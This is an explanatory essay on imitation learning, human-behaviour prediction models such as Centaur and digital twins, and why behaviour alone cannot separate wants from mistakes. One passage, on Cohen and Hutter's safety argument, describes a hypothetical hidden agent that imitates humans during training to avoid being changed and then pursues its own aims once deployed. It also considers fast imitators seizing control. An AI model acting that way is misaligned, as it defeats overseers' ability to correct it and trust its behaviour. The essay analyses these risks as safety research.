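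A system that gives the likeliest answer should avoid some of these errors. Tired radiologists presumably misread different X-rays, and most of their readings are probably still right, so the likeliest diagnosis will often be the one a rested radiologist would give. But neglecting how rare a condition is pushes many radiologists in the same direction, so choosing the likeliest diagnosis would repeat the error. Bias can persist in the same way. Algorithms meant to detect knee pain usually learn to predict a clinician's judgement of the knee, and Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues cite research from 2021 that found clinicians are more likely to miss physical problems in the knees of Black and low-income patients. Training on more records of the same kind would make the system reproduce that pattern more exactly.

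The error is visible in baseball. The rule book defines the strike zone as a rectangle, but the zone umpires call is shorter, wider and roughly oval. A robot umpire trained on their calls would learn the oval. A league could catch this by comparing the calls with the rule book, but a hospital would need other evidence of what was wrong with the patient. The paper says it has less direct evidence of harm from automated expertise than from social media feeds, so we can still only guess how much these inherited errors matter in hospitals.

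### When the copier can't do what the person does

Some designers will accept inherited errors because they want an emulator, which is supposed to make the person's mistakes. But a system may also be unable to do some things the person does well, and then "copy this person" is no longer a clear instruction.

In *Against mimicry*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano imagines a human who stacks some blocks successfully in about 3 seconds on 95% of trials. On the other 5%, the pile collapses after the second block. A robot learning from this human needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can drop them just as the human does. Anyone who wanted the blocks stacked would want the robot to take the 10 seconds. But a robot scored on matching the human would do better by failing every time, which matches on 5% of trials, than by stacking slowly, which the human never does.

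Designers often measure resemblance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities *P* and *Q*:

*D*(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) ln(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*))

The sum covers everything that *P* might do, and it is 0 only if the two sets are identical. It also depends on which set comes first. If the robot's set comes first, a robot that always fails scores ln(1/0.05) = ln 20, or about 3.0 nats. A robot that always stacks slowly scores infinity, because the human's probability of doing that is zero. If the human's set comes first, both robots score infinity, because neither ever stacks the blocks quickly.

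The scores change again if the designer records only whether the tower is standing at the end:

| Measure | Always fails | Always stacks slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of doing what the human does | 5% | 0% |
| Divergence, robot first | 3.0 | infinite |
| Divergence, human first | infinite | infinite |
| Divergence, robot first, recording only whether the tower stands | 3.0 | 0.05 |

Christiano writes that always failing minimises the divergence, which is true when the robot's distribution comes first in the formula. Ordinary prediction training puts the human's first, and the two robots then tie because both divergences are infinite. But suppose each robot has a 0.1% chance of stacking the blocks quickly by luck, and the slow one also drops them 0.1% of the time. The divergence is then about 6.4 for the robot that mostly fails and 6.7 for the one that mostly stacks slowly. Mostly failing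 therefore scores better, because slow stacking earns no credit when the human never does it.

When the designer records only the final tower, slow stacking wins easily. But a robot that built the tower 95% of the time and deliberately knocked it down the other 5% would get a perfect score of 0. The designer's choice of how to measure resemblance therefore also determines what the robot will do.

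A designer could instead count a slow success as a near miss. Suppose each second's difference from the human adds one point, and a collapse in place of a standing tower, or the reverse, adds *c* points. The slow robot is then 7 points off on the 95% of trials where the human succeeds, and *c* points off on the rest. The failing robot is *c* points off on 95% of trials. The slow robot is therefore closer to the human if *c* is more than about 7.4. To set *c*, the designer has to decide how many seconds of delay are as bad as a collapse, and that is a question about what the user wants, which copying was supposed to make unnecessary.

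Zucchet and Linderman note that if the learner can do everything the teacher does, both directions of the divergence have the same best answer, an exact copy. The best answers differ when the learner can't match the teacher. They prove that with the teacher first in the divergence, a fully trained learner of the usual kind ends up less certain than its teacher on average, because it spreads probability over everything the teacher might do. With the learner first, it usually ends up more certain, because it drops the teacher's rarer options. An assistant too simple to follow its owner's habits might therefore make uncertain predictions every evening or stop expecting salad at all, depending on which direction its designer chose.

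The choice affects current language models in practice. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a comparison on mathematics of models trained by a teacher model. Putting the learner first raised scores by 2.45 points on average, but in one setting it also made the answers far longer.

A robot can't always do what the person it imitates does, a problem called misspecification. A self-driving car may be unable to read hand gestures that a human driver notices, and a robot arm without a sense of touch may bring a peg to the edge of a hole but fail to insert it. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) calls the resulting error irreducible, because a better algorithm or more computation won't remove it. The paper argues that since such a learner must make some mistakes, it has to try things out to discover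 which ones are serious. Its method trains the learner to do well under whichever plausible reward function makes it compare worst with the expert. This is cautious, but somebody still has to decide which reward functions are plausible.

### The case for copying

Despite these problems, copying has large practical advantages. When the system can match the person, the designer needs only records of the person's behaviour, not a reward function or a model of the person's errors. Copying is also more common than it sounds. *How common is imitation?* (Christiano, 2016) points out that object recognition systems copy the people who labelled the pictures and translation systems copy human translators.

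Christiano also sees a safety advantage in copying people, because a perfect copy never does anything you wouldn't do. It won't plot to take over the world unless you would. He suggests that if the person is bad at the task, the system can copy a person who has an AI's help. But he objects that realistic copies will be imperfect, and imperfect copies don't guarantee this safety.

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend a weaker safety claim, that advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction. They observe that no human has gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept everyone's extinction if they did. A system that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be a terrible imitation of any human, and easy to tell apart from one. Advanced imitators will probably be good imitators, so they probably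 won't do this. A robot that keeps dropping blocks imitates people badly but harmlessly, so it is not a counterexample to their safety claim.

Most of the paper responds to six arguments that an imitator would still be dangerous, mainly because some goal-seeking process inside it might take over. One argument supposes that training produces a hidden agent with its own aims, which imitates humans faithfully during training to avoid being changed, then pursues its aims once the system is in use. Cohen and Hutter reply that such a system would need a part that works out what a human would do, and that the hidden agent's only job during training would be to approve that part's output. They write that "a rock could do that", so training should replace the agent with something simpler or more useful. They admit that this reply depends on the system's design and isn't conclusive.

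The premise about control looks weaker than these replies. Nobody has taken control of humanity, but nobody has had a good chance to, and some people would surely have taken one. A faithful copy of an ambitious person, running quickly and in thousands of instances, might have opportunities that no human has had. The training records don't show what the person would do with those opportunities, so a good score on them is little evidence of what the copy would do. This weakens the claim about control more than the claim about extinction, since few people want everyone else dead, though that is a judgement about human nature that the prediction score doesn't test.

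An imitator can also leave the range of its records by accident, because a small mistake may put it in a situation the person never faced. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that such mistakes can grow exponentially when the learner doesn't know how its surroundings will respond. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) offers some protection with an imitator that consults the person it is copying, less and less often as it learns. If an event would have been unlikely with the person acting throughout, the paper puts an upper limit on its probability with the imitator acting instead. This protects against a harmful event only if the person is available to consult and would probably have avoided that event.

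Leading language models do more than imitate. According to *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), they are all trained to earn rewards, with a penalty for diverging from a purely predictive model. The paper shows that this penalty can become unreliable when the predictive model only estimates the behaviour that the designers trust. The block-stacking figures suggest one reason for worry. If the predictor gives an action a 5% probability, a system that always takes that action incurs a penalty of ln 20, or 3.0 nats, whether the action is harmless or disastrous.

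### Whom to copy, and in what state

A designer who chooses copying must still decide which version of the person to copy. If the makers of the X-ray system recorded how long each radiologist had been working, they could train it on all the readings, then have it predict what the radiologist would say at the start of a shift, when they are most rested. This works for fatigue because everyone agrees that tired readings are worse. It won't help with a radiologist who always ignores how rare a condition is, because the records contain no better version of that radiologist to copy.

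The kitchen's owner could likewise tell the assistant to act as she does when she orders a week ahead, which would fill the kitchen mostly with salad. She wouldn't have to explain her evenings or put numbers on what she wants, but she would have to know which of her two patterns she wants to keep. She couldn't learn that from the scores. The best possible forecasts have an expected loss of about 0.50 nats for her evenings and 0.58 for her orders, which means only that her orders are slightly harder to predict.

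People also act on information the system doesn't have. Christiano suggests imagining that the user operates the system by remote control, and predicting from the system's sensor readings what the user would do. This makes the system's actions comparable with the user's, but the system still lacks the user's information. If a user buys extra crisps whenever friends are coming, an assistant without access to her calendar has a record only of occasional large orders. If it samples from its forecast, it will buy extra crisps about as often as she does, but in the wrong weeks.

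She might prefer the assistant to copy somebody else, such as a dietitian, or herself with an AI's help. If it copied her with an AI's help, some of the behaviour would come from the AI, so copying alone would no longer guarantee that the assistant never does anything she wouldn't do. Or she might want it to copy her as she would be after a month without crisps, when she would know whether she missed them. Her log contains no such month, so the assistant would have to predict her behaviour from other people's records or from the designer's assumptions about her.

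## How accurately models predict people, and how much of it anyone can explain

If someone has never gone a month without crisps, their AI assistant can only guess from other people's records what they would do after such a month. Researchers have trained models on the recorded choices of tens of thousands of people, and some of these models predict behaviour better than psychologists' theories do. This doesn't mean that they predict any particular person's behaviour well, or better than that person could.

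### Networks against theories of gambling

Gambles made a good early test because economists and psychologists had proposed theories about them for decades. In 2021, Joshua Peterson and colleagues trained a neural network on people's choices in about 13,000 gambling problems. According to *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026), the network captured regularities that all 21 existing theories had missed. It also recovered, from the choices alone, the S-shaped curve that prospect theory uses to describe how people value gains and losses. The theorists were evidently right about the curve, but the value people put on an outcome also depended on its context in ways nobody had formalised.

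Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes how Peterson and colleagues also put networks inside the theories. Expected utility theory values a gamble as Σ *u*(*z*)*p*, where *u*(*z*) is how much the person values prize *z* and *p* is the probability of winning it. Prospect theory replaces *p* with *π*(*p*), because people may treat a 1% chance as though it were larger. Researchers usually pick formulas for *u* and *π*, but here a network learned both functions from the data. Prospect theory predicted new choices better with the learned functions than with the usual formulas, so some of its errors came from the formulas rather than its basic idea. But it did only slightly better than expected utility theory with a learned *u*, even though expected utility theory doesn't distort probabilities.

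### How much there is to explain

Even a perfect theory of gambling would make some wrong predictions, because people answer the same question differently at different times. The noise ceiling is the best prediction score possible given this inconsistency. In a laboratory, researchers can estimate it by collecting many answers to each question and storing the best forecast for each question in a lookup table. With messier data, they train a flexible neural network and use its score as an estimate of the ceiling.

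Liang describes a measure called completeness, which places a theory between a naive forecast and the ceiling:

completeness = (naive error − theory's error) / (naive error − lowest achievable error)

Suppose a theory about the kitchen's owner predicts a 60% chance every evening that she will eat crisps. Its expected loss is 0.59 nats, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss and 0.50 for the best forecast. The theory is therefore about 53% complete, because it achieves 0.10 of the possible 0.19 improvement over a coin toss. If the log also recorded her tiredness, and tiredness determined what she ate, the lowest achievable loss would fall almost to zero. The theory's completeness would drop to about 15%, although neither the theory nor the owner had changed. A noise ceiling applies only to a particular set of inputs, and some of what looks like noise may have a cause that nobody recorded.

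By this measure, economists' theories predict some simple choices about as well as networks do. Liang reports that the theories are nearly complete for the prices people put on gambles with two or three possible outcomes, and for average cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They are far less complete for gambles with unknown probabilities, for people's first moves in games, and for choices between pairs of gambles, the kind of choice Peterson's network learned to predict. Nobody has yet worked out what separates the well-understood problems from the others.

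A theory can also score well just by being flexible. Fudenberg and colleagues tested this in 2023 by fitting a popular version of prospect theory to randomly generated prices for two-outcome gambles. It scored 0.28 on a scale where 0 means a theory can fit anything and 1 means it fits random prices no better than a naive baseline. Its success with real people's prices for these gambles is therefore weaker evidence for the theory than it seems.

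Networks have the opposite problem, because they fit familiar data closely but may not generalise to new data. Liang describes a comparison in which researchers trained models of risk preferences on one data set and tested them on another. Networks and similar algorithms predicted better than economic theories within a data set but worse across data sets. The theories did better when the new data involved different gambles. Similarly, an assistant trained on its owner's weekday dinners might predict those very well, but predict what she eats on holiday less accurately than a crude theory of her tastes would.

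Researchers can sometimes close the gap by looking at the cases where the network predicts better. Drew Fudenberg and Annie Liang did this with a theory of games in which each player picks the best reply to an opponent who moves at random. They listed the games in which an algorithm had predicted people's play correctly and the theory hadn't, and noticed that people in those games were avoiding risk. Adding this one assumption to the theory was enough to match the algorithm, and the revised theory also predicted play well in new games.

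### Centaur

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced Centaur, a single model meant to predict behaviour across much of experimental psychology. They assembled a dataset called Psych-101 from 160 experiments on topics such as memory, learning and decision-making, in which 60,092 participants made about 10.7 million choices. They rewrote each participant's session as text, then trained Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers), to predict each choice. They left the original model unchanged and trained only a small add-on, equal to 0.15% of its size.

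On participants whose data Binz and colleagues had held back, Centaur's average loss was 0.44 nats, compared with 0.56 for theories designed for the particular experiments and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. A model that always gave people's actual choices a probability of 64% would have a loss of 0.44, and one that always gave them 57% would have a loss of 0.56. Centaur beat the specialised theories in all but one experiment, though its average lead was not enormous. Plain Llama came close to the specialised theories, although it was not built as a theory of behaviour.

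Centaur had an advantage in this contest because, before each prediction, it could read everything the participant had done so far in the session and adapt to that person. Some of the theories also learn from earlier trials, but Binz and colleagues gave each theory one set of parameters for all participants, so the theory couldn't allow for one person being more cautious than another.

In a smaller case study, Binz and colleagues fitted the theories to each participant separately, and a readable theory eventually matched Centaur. Participants chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts, some more reliable than others, had rated them positively. The researchers asked DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons in steps, to explain the choices. It suggested that people picked the product with more positive ratings and used the best expert only to break ties. The researchers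 turned this into a formula and scored it with the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters. Lower scores are better, and the formula scored 181.7 against Centaur's 72.5.

They then looked at choices that Centaur had predicted well and the formula hadn't. In all of these, the participant had picked the product with fewer positive ratings but the approval of a better expert. People were evidently weighing the two considerations together instead of using one only to break ties. A formula that averaged them scored 71.7, level with Centaur. This method, called scientific regret minimisation, uses a network's predictions to find what a theory has missed. It worked very well here, although the task was simple and the study had fewer than 100 participants.

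Centaur also kept its lead when the experiments changed a little. It was trained on a version of one game with stories about spaceships, and when these were replaced with stories about magic carpets, its loss was 0.51, compared with 0.61 for the specialised theory. The evidence for larger changes is more mixed. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people sort cards by a hidden rule that changes without warning. Centaur had not been trained on this test, and it predicted people's choices less well than a specialised model did.

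In the same paper, Centaur also took the test itself, which is closer to emulation than prediction. It made many more errors than people do, often by sticking with an old rule. In another task, some of its runs never adapted after the rewards switched sides. When Centaur only has to predict a person's next choice, its input includes what that person did on every earlier trial, which provides constant evidence of how people behave, whereas when it acts alone it has only its own earlier choices to go on, including its mistakes.

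### Small models and familiar experiments

Oh and Gobet asked how much of this accuracy required a model as large as Centaur. They trained fourteen smaller models, with 135 million to 14 billion parameters, on the same data. Model size hardly mattered for predicting held-out participants in familiar experiments. Models with 0.6 to 1 billion parameters matched Oh and Gobet's reproduction of Centaur if the add-on was large enough.

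The eight models they compared most closely had losses between 0.509 and 0.537 on familiar experiments. These figures aren't comparable with the 0.44 above, because they are averages over a different set of tasks from the one Binz and colleagues used. Training a 0.6-billion-parameter model on human choices cut its loss by 0.203, while replacing it with a 14-billion-parameter model cut the loss by only another 0.019. On 18 new experiments, the same eight models' losses ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, and the larger models did clearly better. Only three of the fourteen trained models beat a 14-billion-parameter model never trained on human choices in this way.

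Oh and Gobet suggest that the models had come close to the noise ceiling on familiar experiments. If so, psychologists could use the models to estimate how much of the behaviour in those experiments remains to be explained, but not in new kinds of experiment. Oh and Gobet admit that the plateau could instead reflect a limit of the training method. Fourteen models that all learn in the same way might level off at the same accuracy even if people are more predictable than that.

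### The dispute over shortcuts

A model could score highly while ignoring what an experiment is about. If someone has pressed the left button six times running, "left" is a decent guess for the seventh, whatever the buttons do. Xie and Zhu raised this possibility in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (2025). They found that Centaur kept much of its accuracy when they reduced its input to the participant's past choices, and other critics found the same when they removed the task instructions. A person could hardly take part in a task normally without knowing what it was, so these results suggested that Centaur wasn't modelling what participants were doing.

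Oh and Gobet repeated the test on more experiments and removed information in stages. They measured how much of a model's advantage over random guessing remained after each stage. A score of 1 means the model kept its whole advantage, 0 means it did no better than guessing, and a negative score means it did worse. The table gives averages over 27 experiments.

| What the model could still see | Advantage retained |
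|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 |
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 |
| Past choices and the layout of each trial, with the content of stimuli and feedback masked | −0.12 |
| Past choices only | −0.26 |

Masking replaced details such as "a big black square" with "a shape", and the number of points won with "some points". Oh and Gobet write that this destroyed 75.7% of the learned information. That figure understates the loss because it is a share of the total fall from 1.00 to −0.26. By the time these details were masked, the models had lost their entire advantage over guessing.

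Both sides' measurements can be right. Even without the instructions, a model that reads "You see a big black square. You press C. The correct category is R" can work out the task. In Xie and Zhu's test, past choices alone gave high accuracy on two tasks in which each choice depends heavily on earlier ones. Oh and Gobet tested 27 tasks, including those two, and found that the result didn't hold on average. The models evidently rely on past choices where those are informative and on the stimuli elsewhere.

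Oh and Gobet go too far, though, when they conclude that past choices aren't enough for good predictions. They removed the information from models that had been trained on complete transcripts, and such models can do badly because the input is unfamiliar. A model trained on past choices alone could have scored 0 by guessing at random, so −0.26 can't be the best possible score from those choices. The test shows that these models use the content of an experiment, but it doesn't rule out predicting well from past choices alone.

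A model can also use the right information without explaining behaviour. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) tested language models on a well-known learning experiment in which participants make two linked choices to earn a reward. Models given a description of the experiment's structure, but no training on it, came close to Centaur's fit, and in some cases the difference was not statistically significant. Da Pelo and colleagues conclude that a good fit can't show that a model works as people do, since differently built systems can produce the same behaviour. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. Oh and Gobet defend such models as instruments but agree that the models explain nothing about how people arrive at a choice.

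In *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) point out that psychologists usually design an experiment so that rival theories make different predictions for a few of its conditions. A model could predict most of the data well and still fail on those few. They recommend checking those conditions directly, and comparing several models to find out which features a model needs in order to behave as people do. An average loss over ten million choices can't show how a model does on those conditions or which of its features matter.

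### Predicting one person

Results for individuals are weaker. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built a digital twin of each person by giving a language model their answers to more than 500 questions about personality, reasoning, money and other subjects. They then invited the same people to 19 new studies and gave the twins the same questions. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as how willing a person was to share a particular article.

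Peng and colleagues scored the twins on accuracy and correlation. Accuracy is 1 minus the average gap between a person's answer and the twin's, divided by the scale's range. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 0.833. Correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that gave higher answers than other twins. The researchers also tested models that had only 14 demographic facts about the person, such as age, income and political party, or no personal information.

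| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Model with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Model with over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The hundreds of extra answers made no statistically significant difference to accuracy. They improved the correlation, but a correlation of 0.197 means differences between the twins account for only about 4% of the differences between the people. The best version Peng and colleagues tried reached a correlation of 0.232.

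One measure can improve while the other stays the same. Suppose two people with similar backgrounds rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. A model with only demographic facts predicts 3 for both, which is off by one point each time. A fuller twin might predict 3 and 5, which is also off by one point each time but puts the two people in the right order. This helps a designer who wants to know which of two customers is more anxious, but not an assistant that has to decide how to treat one owner.

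The twins were also too much alike. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Even with hundreds of a person's answers to draw on, a twin was on average closer to the model with no personal information (a gap of 0.175 of the scale) than to its own human (0.252).

### Why other studies report higher scores

These results seem to conflict with those of Joon Sung Park and colleagues, who had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. Peng and colleagues cite a relative accuracy of 85% for the resulting agents on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. *Synthetic Personalities*, citing a 2026 paper by Park and colleagues, gives 83% for agents given only the interviews and 86% for agents that also had survey answers.

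Park and colleagues calculated this relative accuracy by asking participants the same questions again two weeks later, then dividing the agent's accuracy by the participant's own consistency. An agent that matched a person's answers as well as the person did two weeks later would score 100%. This adjustment, called test-retest normalisation, is reasonable, because a model shouldn't be penalised for missing answers that the person wouldn't repeat. But it raises every score, including those of models given no information about the person.

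In an earlier test, the kind of twins that Peng and colleagues used had an accuracy of 72%, or a relative accuracy of 88% after normalisation, which implies that people matched their own earlier answers with an accuracy of about 82%. If people were equally consistent in the 19 new studies, the full twins would have a relative accuracy of about 91%, and the model with no personal information about 90%. These figures are only illustrative, because people may have been more or less consistent in the new studies. But a relative accuracy of 85% or 90% is evidently hard to interpret without knowing what a model without the personal data would have scored.

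Park and colleagues did report a comparison of this kind. Their agents given only demographic facts had a relative accuracy of 74%, so the interviews added nine percentage points, much more than the 500 answers added in the study by Peng and colleagues. Interviews may be a better source than questionnaires, but Peng and colleagues point out that, without access to the transcripts, outsiders can't check how closely the interviews overlapped with the test questions.

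Park and colleagues also reported a much higher correlation, but they calculated it across many questions for one person at a time, comparing the agent's answers with that person's. Peng and colleagues took one question at a time and calculated the correlation across people. A twin can have a high correlation across questions without being able to tell people apart. If nearly everyone in a survey approves of libraries and disapproves of littering, a twin that knew only this would correlate highly with almost every respondent. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, calculated both kinds of correlation for the same twins. The correlations across questions were medium to large, while those across people were mostly below 0.30 and, for about half of the tasks, no better than a random baseline.

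The twins in *Synthetic Personalities* are an exception, with a correlation across people of up to 0.590. The researchers built them from a long-running German household survey and tested them on 183 held-out questions from that survey. Predicting a missing answer from a person's other answers to the same survey is presumably easier than predicting a response to an unfamiliar study, and 0.590 was the best result from 60 ways of building the twins. Still, it suggests that a model can tell people apart fairly well when the new questions resemble the old ones, as an owner's next dinner usually resembles earlier dinners.

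### Helpful models and personal details

Some of the twins' problems may come from the language models they are built on. Companies turn a text-predicting base model into an assistant through post-training, which teaches it to follow requests and give correct answers. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects predictions of human behaviour, using Psych-201, a successor to Psych-101 with 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses. In almost every direct comparison, the base model predicted people better than its post-trained version.

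The differences were small, averaging between 0.07 and 0.14 standard deviations depending on the kind of post-training, but they have grown in newer models. In the Qwen family, the gap between the base model and the assistant rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5. The researchers also found that an assistant's single most likely answer was right less often than the base model's. Overconfidence therefore can't fully explain the gap, because an assistant that only understated how much people vary would still have a most likely answer that was right as often as the base model's.

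Zhang and Ma's human benchmark included an experiment on anchoring, in which an irrelevant number sways people's estimates of how many African countries there are. The number hardly affected Zhang and Ma's twins, and those built on one model gave the correct answer, 54, in 99.95% of cases. Depending on which of six models they used, the twins reproduced between 5 and 11 of 16 effects that researchers had found in the people they were modelled on.

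Training on human choices can reverse the loss. Centaur predicted new tasks in Psych-201 better than its starting model did, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. But the twins Peng and colleagues built on Centaur did worse than twins built on GPT-4.1, perhaps because Centaur's underlying model was weaker or because the question format differed from its training data.

The Psych-201 study also tested whether models predict individuals better when given the person's age, gender, nationality, education and, where available, diagnoses and questionnaire scores. The effect was negligible, ranging from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations. It stayed negligible even in experiments on child development, where age is known to matter. One likely reason is that the model already had the person's earlier choices in the same experiment, so background information probably added little. It could add more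 for Peng's twins, which were predicting responses in a new study.

Researchers cannot use Psych-101 or Psych-201 to test whether a person's behaviour in one setting helps to predict it in another because, as Oh and Gobet note, no individual in either dataset is observed across several experiments. A model trained on these datasets can learn how people gamble and how they cooperate, but not whether people who gamble cautiously also cooperate cautiously.

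### The person's own forecast

All of these studies measure how well a model's answers match a person's, not whether the model forecasts those answers better than the person would. Test-retest scores come fairly close to that comparison, because what someone said two weeks ago is a simple forecast of what they will say today. People's earlier answers predicted their later ones with an accuracy of about 82%, compared with 72% for the twins. The comparison is a little unfair to the twins, which weren't given the person's earlier answer to the question. After a year, a kitchen assistant would have records of its owner facing much the same choice hundreds of times.

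Many of the outcomes in Peng's studies were also intentions, such as how likely a person was to apply for a job. Getting better at predicting intentions could make a twin worse at predicting behaviour. A twin that perfectly reproduced the students' forecasts in the daffodil study would overestimate sales by almost a factor of two. A model trained on past sales wouldn't make this mistake, though it might be poor at predicting which students would buy.

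This difference matters when comparing a person's forecasts with a model's. Suppose the kitchen's owner gives a probability each evening that she will eat crisps. She is too optimistic about herself, so she says 50% on evenings when she will eat them and 5% on evenings when she won't. Her expected loss is 0.8 × 0.69 + 0.2 × 0.05, or about 0.56 nats. The assistant always forecasts 80% and does better, with a loss of 0.50. But her forecasts separate the two kinds of evening perfectly, perhaps because she knows when she will be tired. An assistant that learned to treat her "50%" as "certain" would predict almost every evening correctly.

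A designer who saw only the two scores would stop asking her and lose the most useful information available. Real people are probably somewhere in between, like the students whose voting forecasts were too optimistic but still slightly more informative than a stranger's.

### Regularities that nobody can label

Trained models outperform published theories most clearly in experiments like those they trained on. Their lead is much less secure in new kinds of experiment, and for one person in an unfamiliar study they add little to what demographic facts already provide. An assistant that has tracked its owner's dinners for years is predicting behaviour like the behaviour it learned from, so it may well come to predict her dinners better than anyone can explain them. Prediction without explanation suits a supermarket, but it creates a problem for a designer who wants to serve her.

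When researchers can put a regularity into words, they can ask people about it. They could ask the participants who chose between products whether they meant to follow the best expert against the majority. Some might call it good sense, and others might say they had been careless. If Binz and colleagues had stopped at Centaur's better score, they would have known that participants' choices contained a further pattern, but they could not have asked about it because they would not have known what it was.

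Research on judges shows how much work such a translation can take. In a 2024 study that Liang describes, Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan trained an algorithm to predict from a defendant's mugshot whether a judge would order detention before trial. To find out what the algorithm had learned, they generated pairs of artificial faces that differed mainly in the predicted chance of detention, and asked people to describe the difference. People said that some faces looked better groomed or heavier, and judges released such defendants more often. Once people have identified grooming as a factor, a court can decide that it shouldn't count. A system that copied the judges' decisions would have used grooming from the start, and the judges, like the stocking shoppers, might have been surprised to learn that it affected them.

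A designer can't assume that whatever the theories fail to explain is error. In Peterson's network, the value of an outcome depends on its context, and this may be sensible, as when an umbrella is worth more to someone on a rainy day. Even a pattern with a name, such as risk aversion, can reflect either what a person wants or a mistake about the odds, and more records of the same choices may not show which.

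Post-trained models' answers already favour one side in such cases, although perhaps nobody chose it deliberately. One experiment that Zhang and Ma used concerns omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more severely than harm caused by doing nothing. About 45% of people typically refuse the vaccine in its scenario, while the refusal rates that Zhang and Ma report for twins range from 0.2% to 9.4%. Those twins predict people poorly, but whether they would be better advisers depends on whether the people who refused had made a mistake or held a moral view about causing harm, and even a model that predicted every refusal correctly wouldn't show which.

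## Why behaviour alone does not separate wants from mistakes

A designer may be unable to tell whether someone refused a vaccine by mistake or on moral grounds. In 2015 Paul Christiano examined whether enough data would settle such questions, using a thought experiment he called the easy goal inference problem.

### With all the data in the world

Suppose a designer has a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of experiences, and a computer with unlimited speed and memory. The designer has to work out what the person wants, and any reasonable approximation in any reasonable form will do. For the kitchen's owner, the table would cover evenings after a bad day at work and a month without crisps, which her log doesn't include. It would also contain her answer to every question anyone could ask her. Christiano called this the easy version of the problem because it removes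 the practical obstacles, but he thought even this version was far from solved.

A table of what a person would do in every situation predicts her perfectly, so the designer has nothing to gain from a more accurate model. A system that acts on the table will do exactly what she would do, including her mistakes. To do better than her, it needs an error model that identifies which parts of her behaviour to leave out. Christiano therefore regards the error model as the main part of the problem. Designers usually choose between models by how well they predict behaviour, but two error models can make identical predictions while classifying different actions as mistakes.

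Christiano also doubted that anyone could write a good model of human error by hand. Existing models mostly add random noise to sensible choices, whereas real decisions come from many interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction. He thought the most likely principled answer to what the brain optimises would be something like reproductive success, which wouldn't help an AI do someone's shopping. Describing all the ways people fall short might be as hard as describing everything they do. He accepted that simple error models work in narrow tasks where people behave almost rationally, such as driving from one place to another, but he didn't expect them to work for designing a city or running a company.

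### Any want fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann proved a version of this. They assume that the designer knows the person's policy *π* completely and wants to find a planner *p* and a reward function *R* that together produce it, so *p*(*R*) = *π*. Their first theorem states that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function.

The proof uses a planner *p* that produces *π* whatever reward function it receives. Then *p*(*R*) = *π* for every *R*, whether *R* describes somebody who hates crisps or somebody who loves them. Nobody believes that the kitchen's owner has such a planner, but the designer can't rule it out from her behaviour and has to do so on other grounds.

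A designer who makes no assumptions about which behaviour is mistaken can't avoid the risk by making the system cautious. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a result about regret, which is how much less reward a plan earns than the best available plan. Whatever the system does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the maximum possible. Every reward function is compatible with the person's behaviour, so the system can't rule that one out.

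Behaviour doesn't determine a reward function exactly, even for someone who makes no systematic mistakes. For example, doubling all of a person's rewards wouldn't change which plan is best for her. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a more general result for agents that choose better actions more often. Their behaviour determines the reward only up to a "potential", an amount added when the agent enters a situation and subtracted when it leaves. This ambiguity is mostly harmless, because potentials don't change which plan is best as long as the surroundings work in the same way. Ambiguity about the planner, meaning how a person turns rewards into actions, is worse because two reward functions that fit the same person's behaviour can imply opposite plans.

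### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Scientists also have infinitely many theories that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether this preference, known as Occam's razor, would pick out the right planner and reward function. They measured complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the pair.

Their argument starts from a lower limit. Any pair that fits the person can generate her policy, because a program only has to apply the planner to the reward function. No such pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself. They then construct three absurd pairs by adding a few instructions to the policy:

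- The person wants nothing at all, and her planner follows the policy anyway.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for whatever action the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else, and she always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person gets −1 for whatever action the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else, and she always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

All three pairs reproduce her behaviour perfectly and are barely more complex than the policy, so they are among the simplest explanations. A system that accepted the second pair would classify everything she does as a complete success and find nothing to improve.

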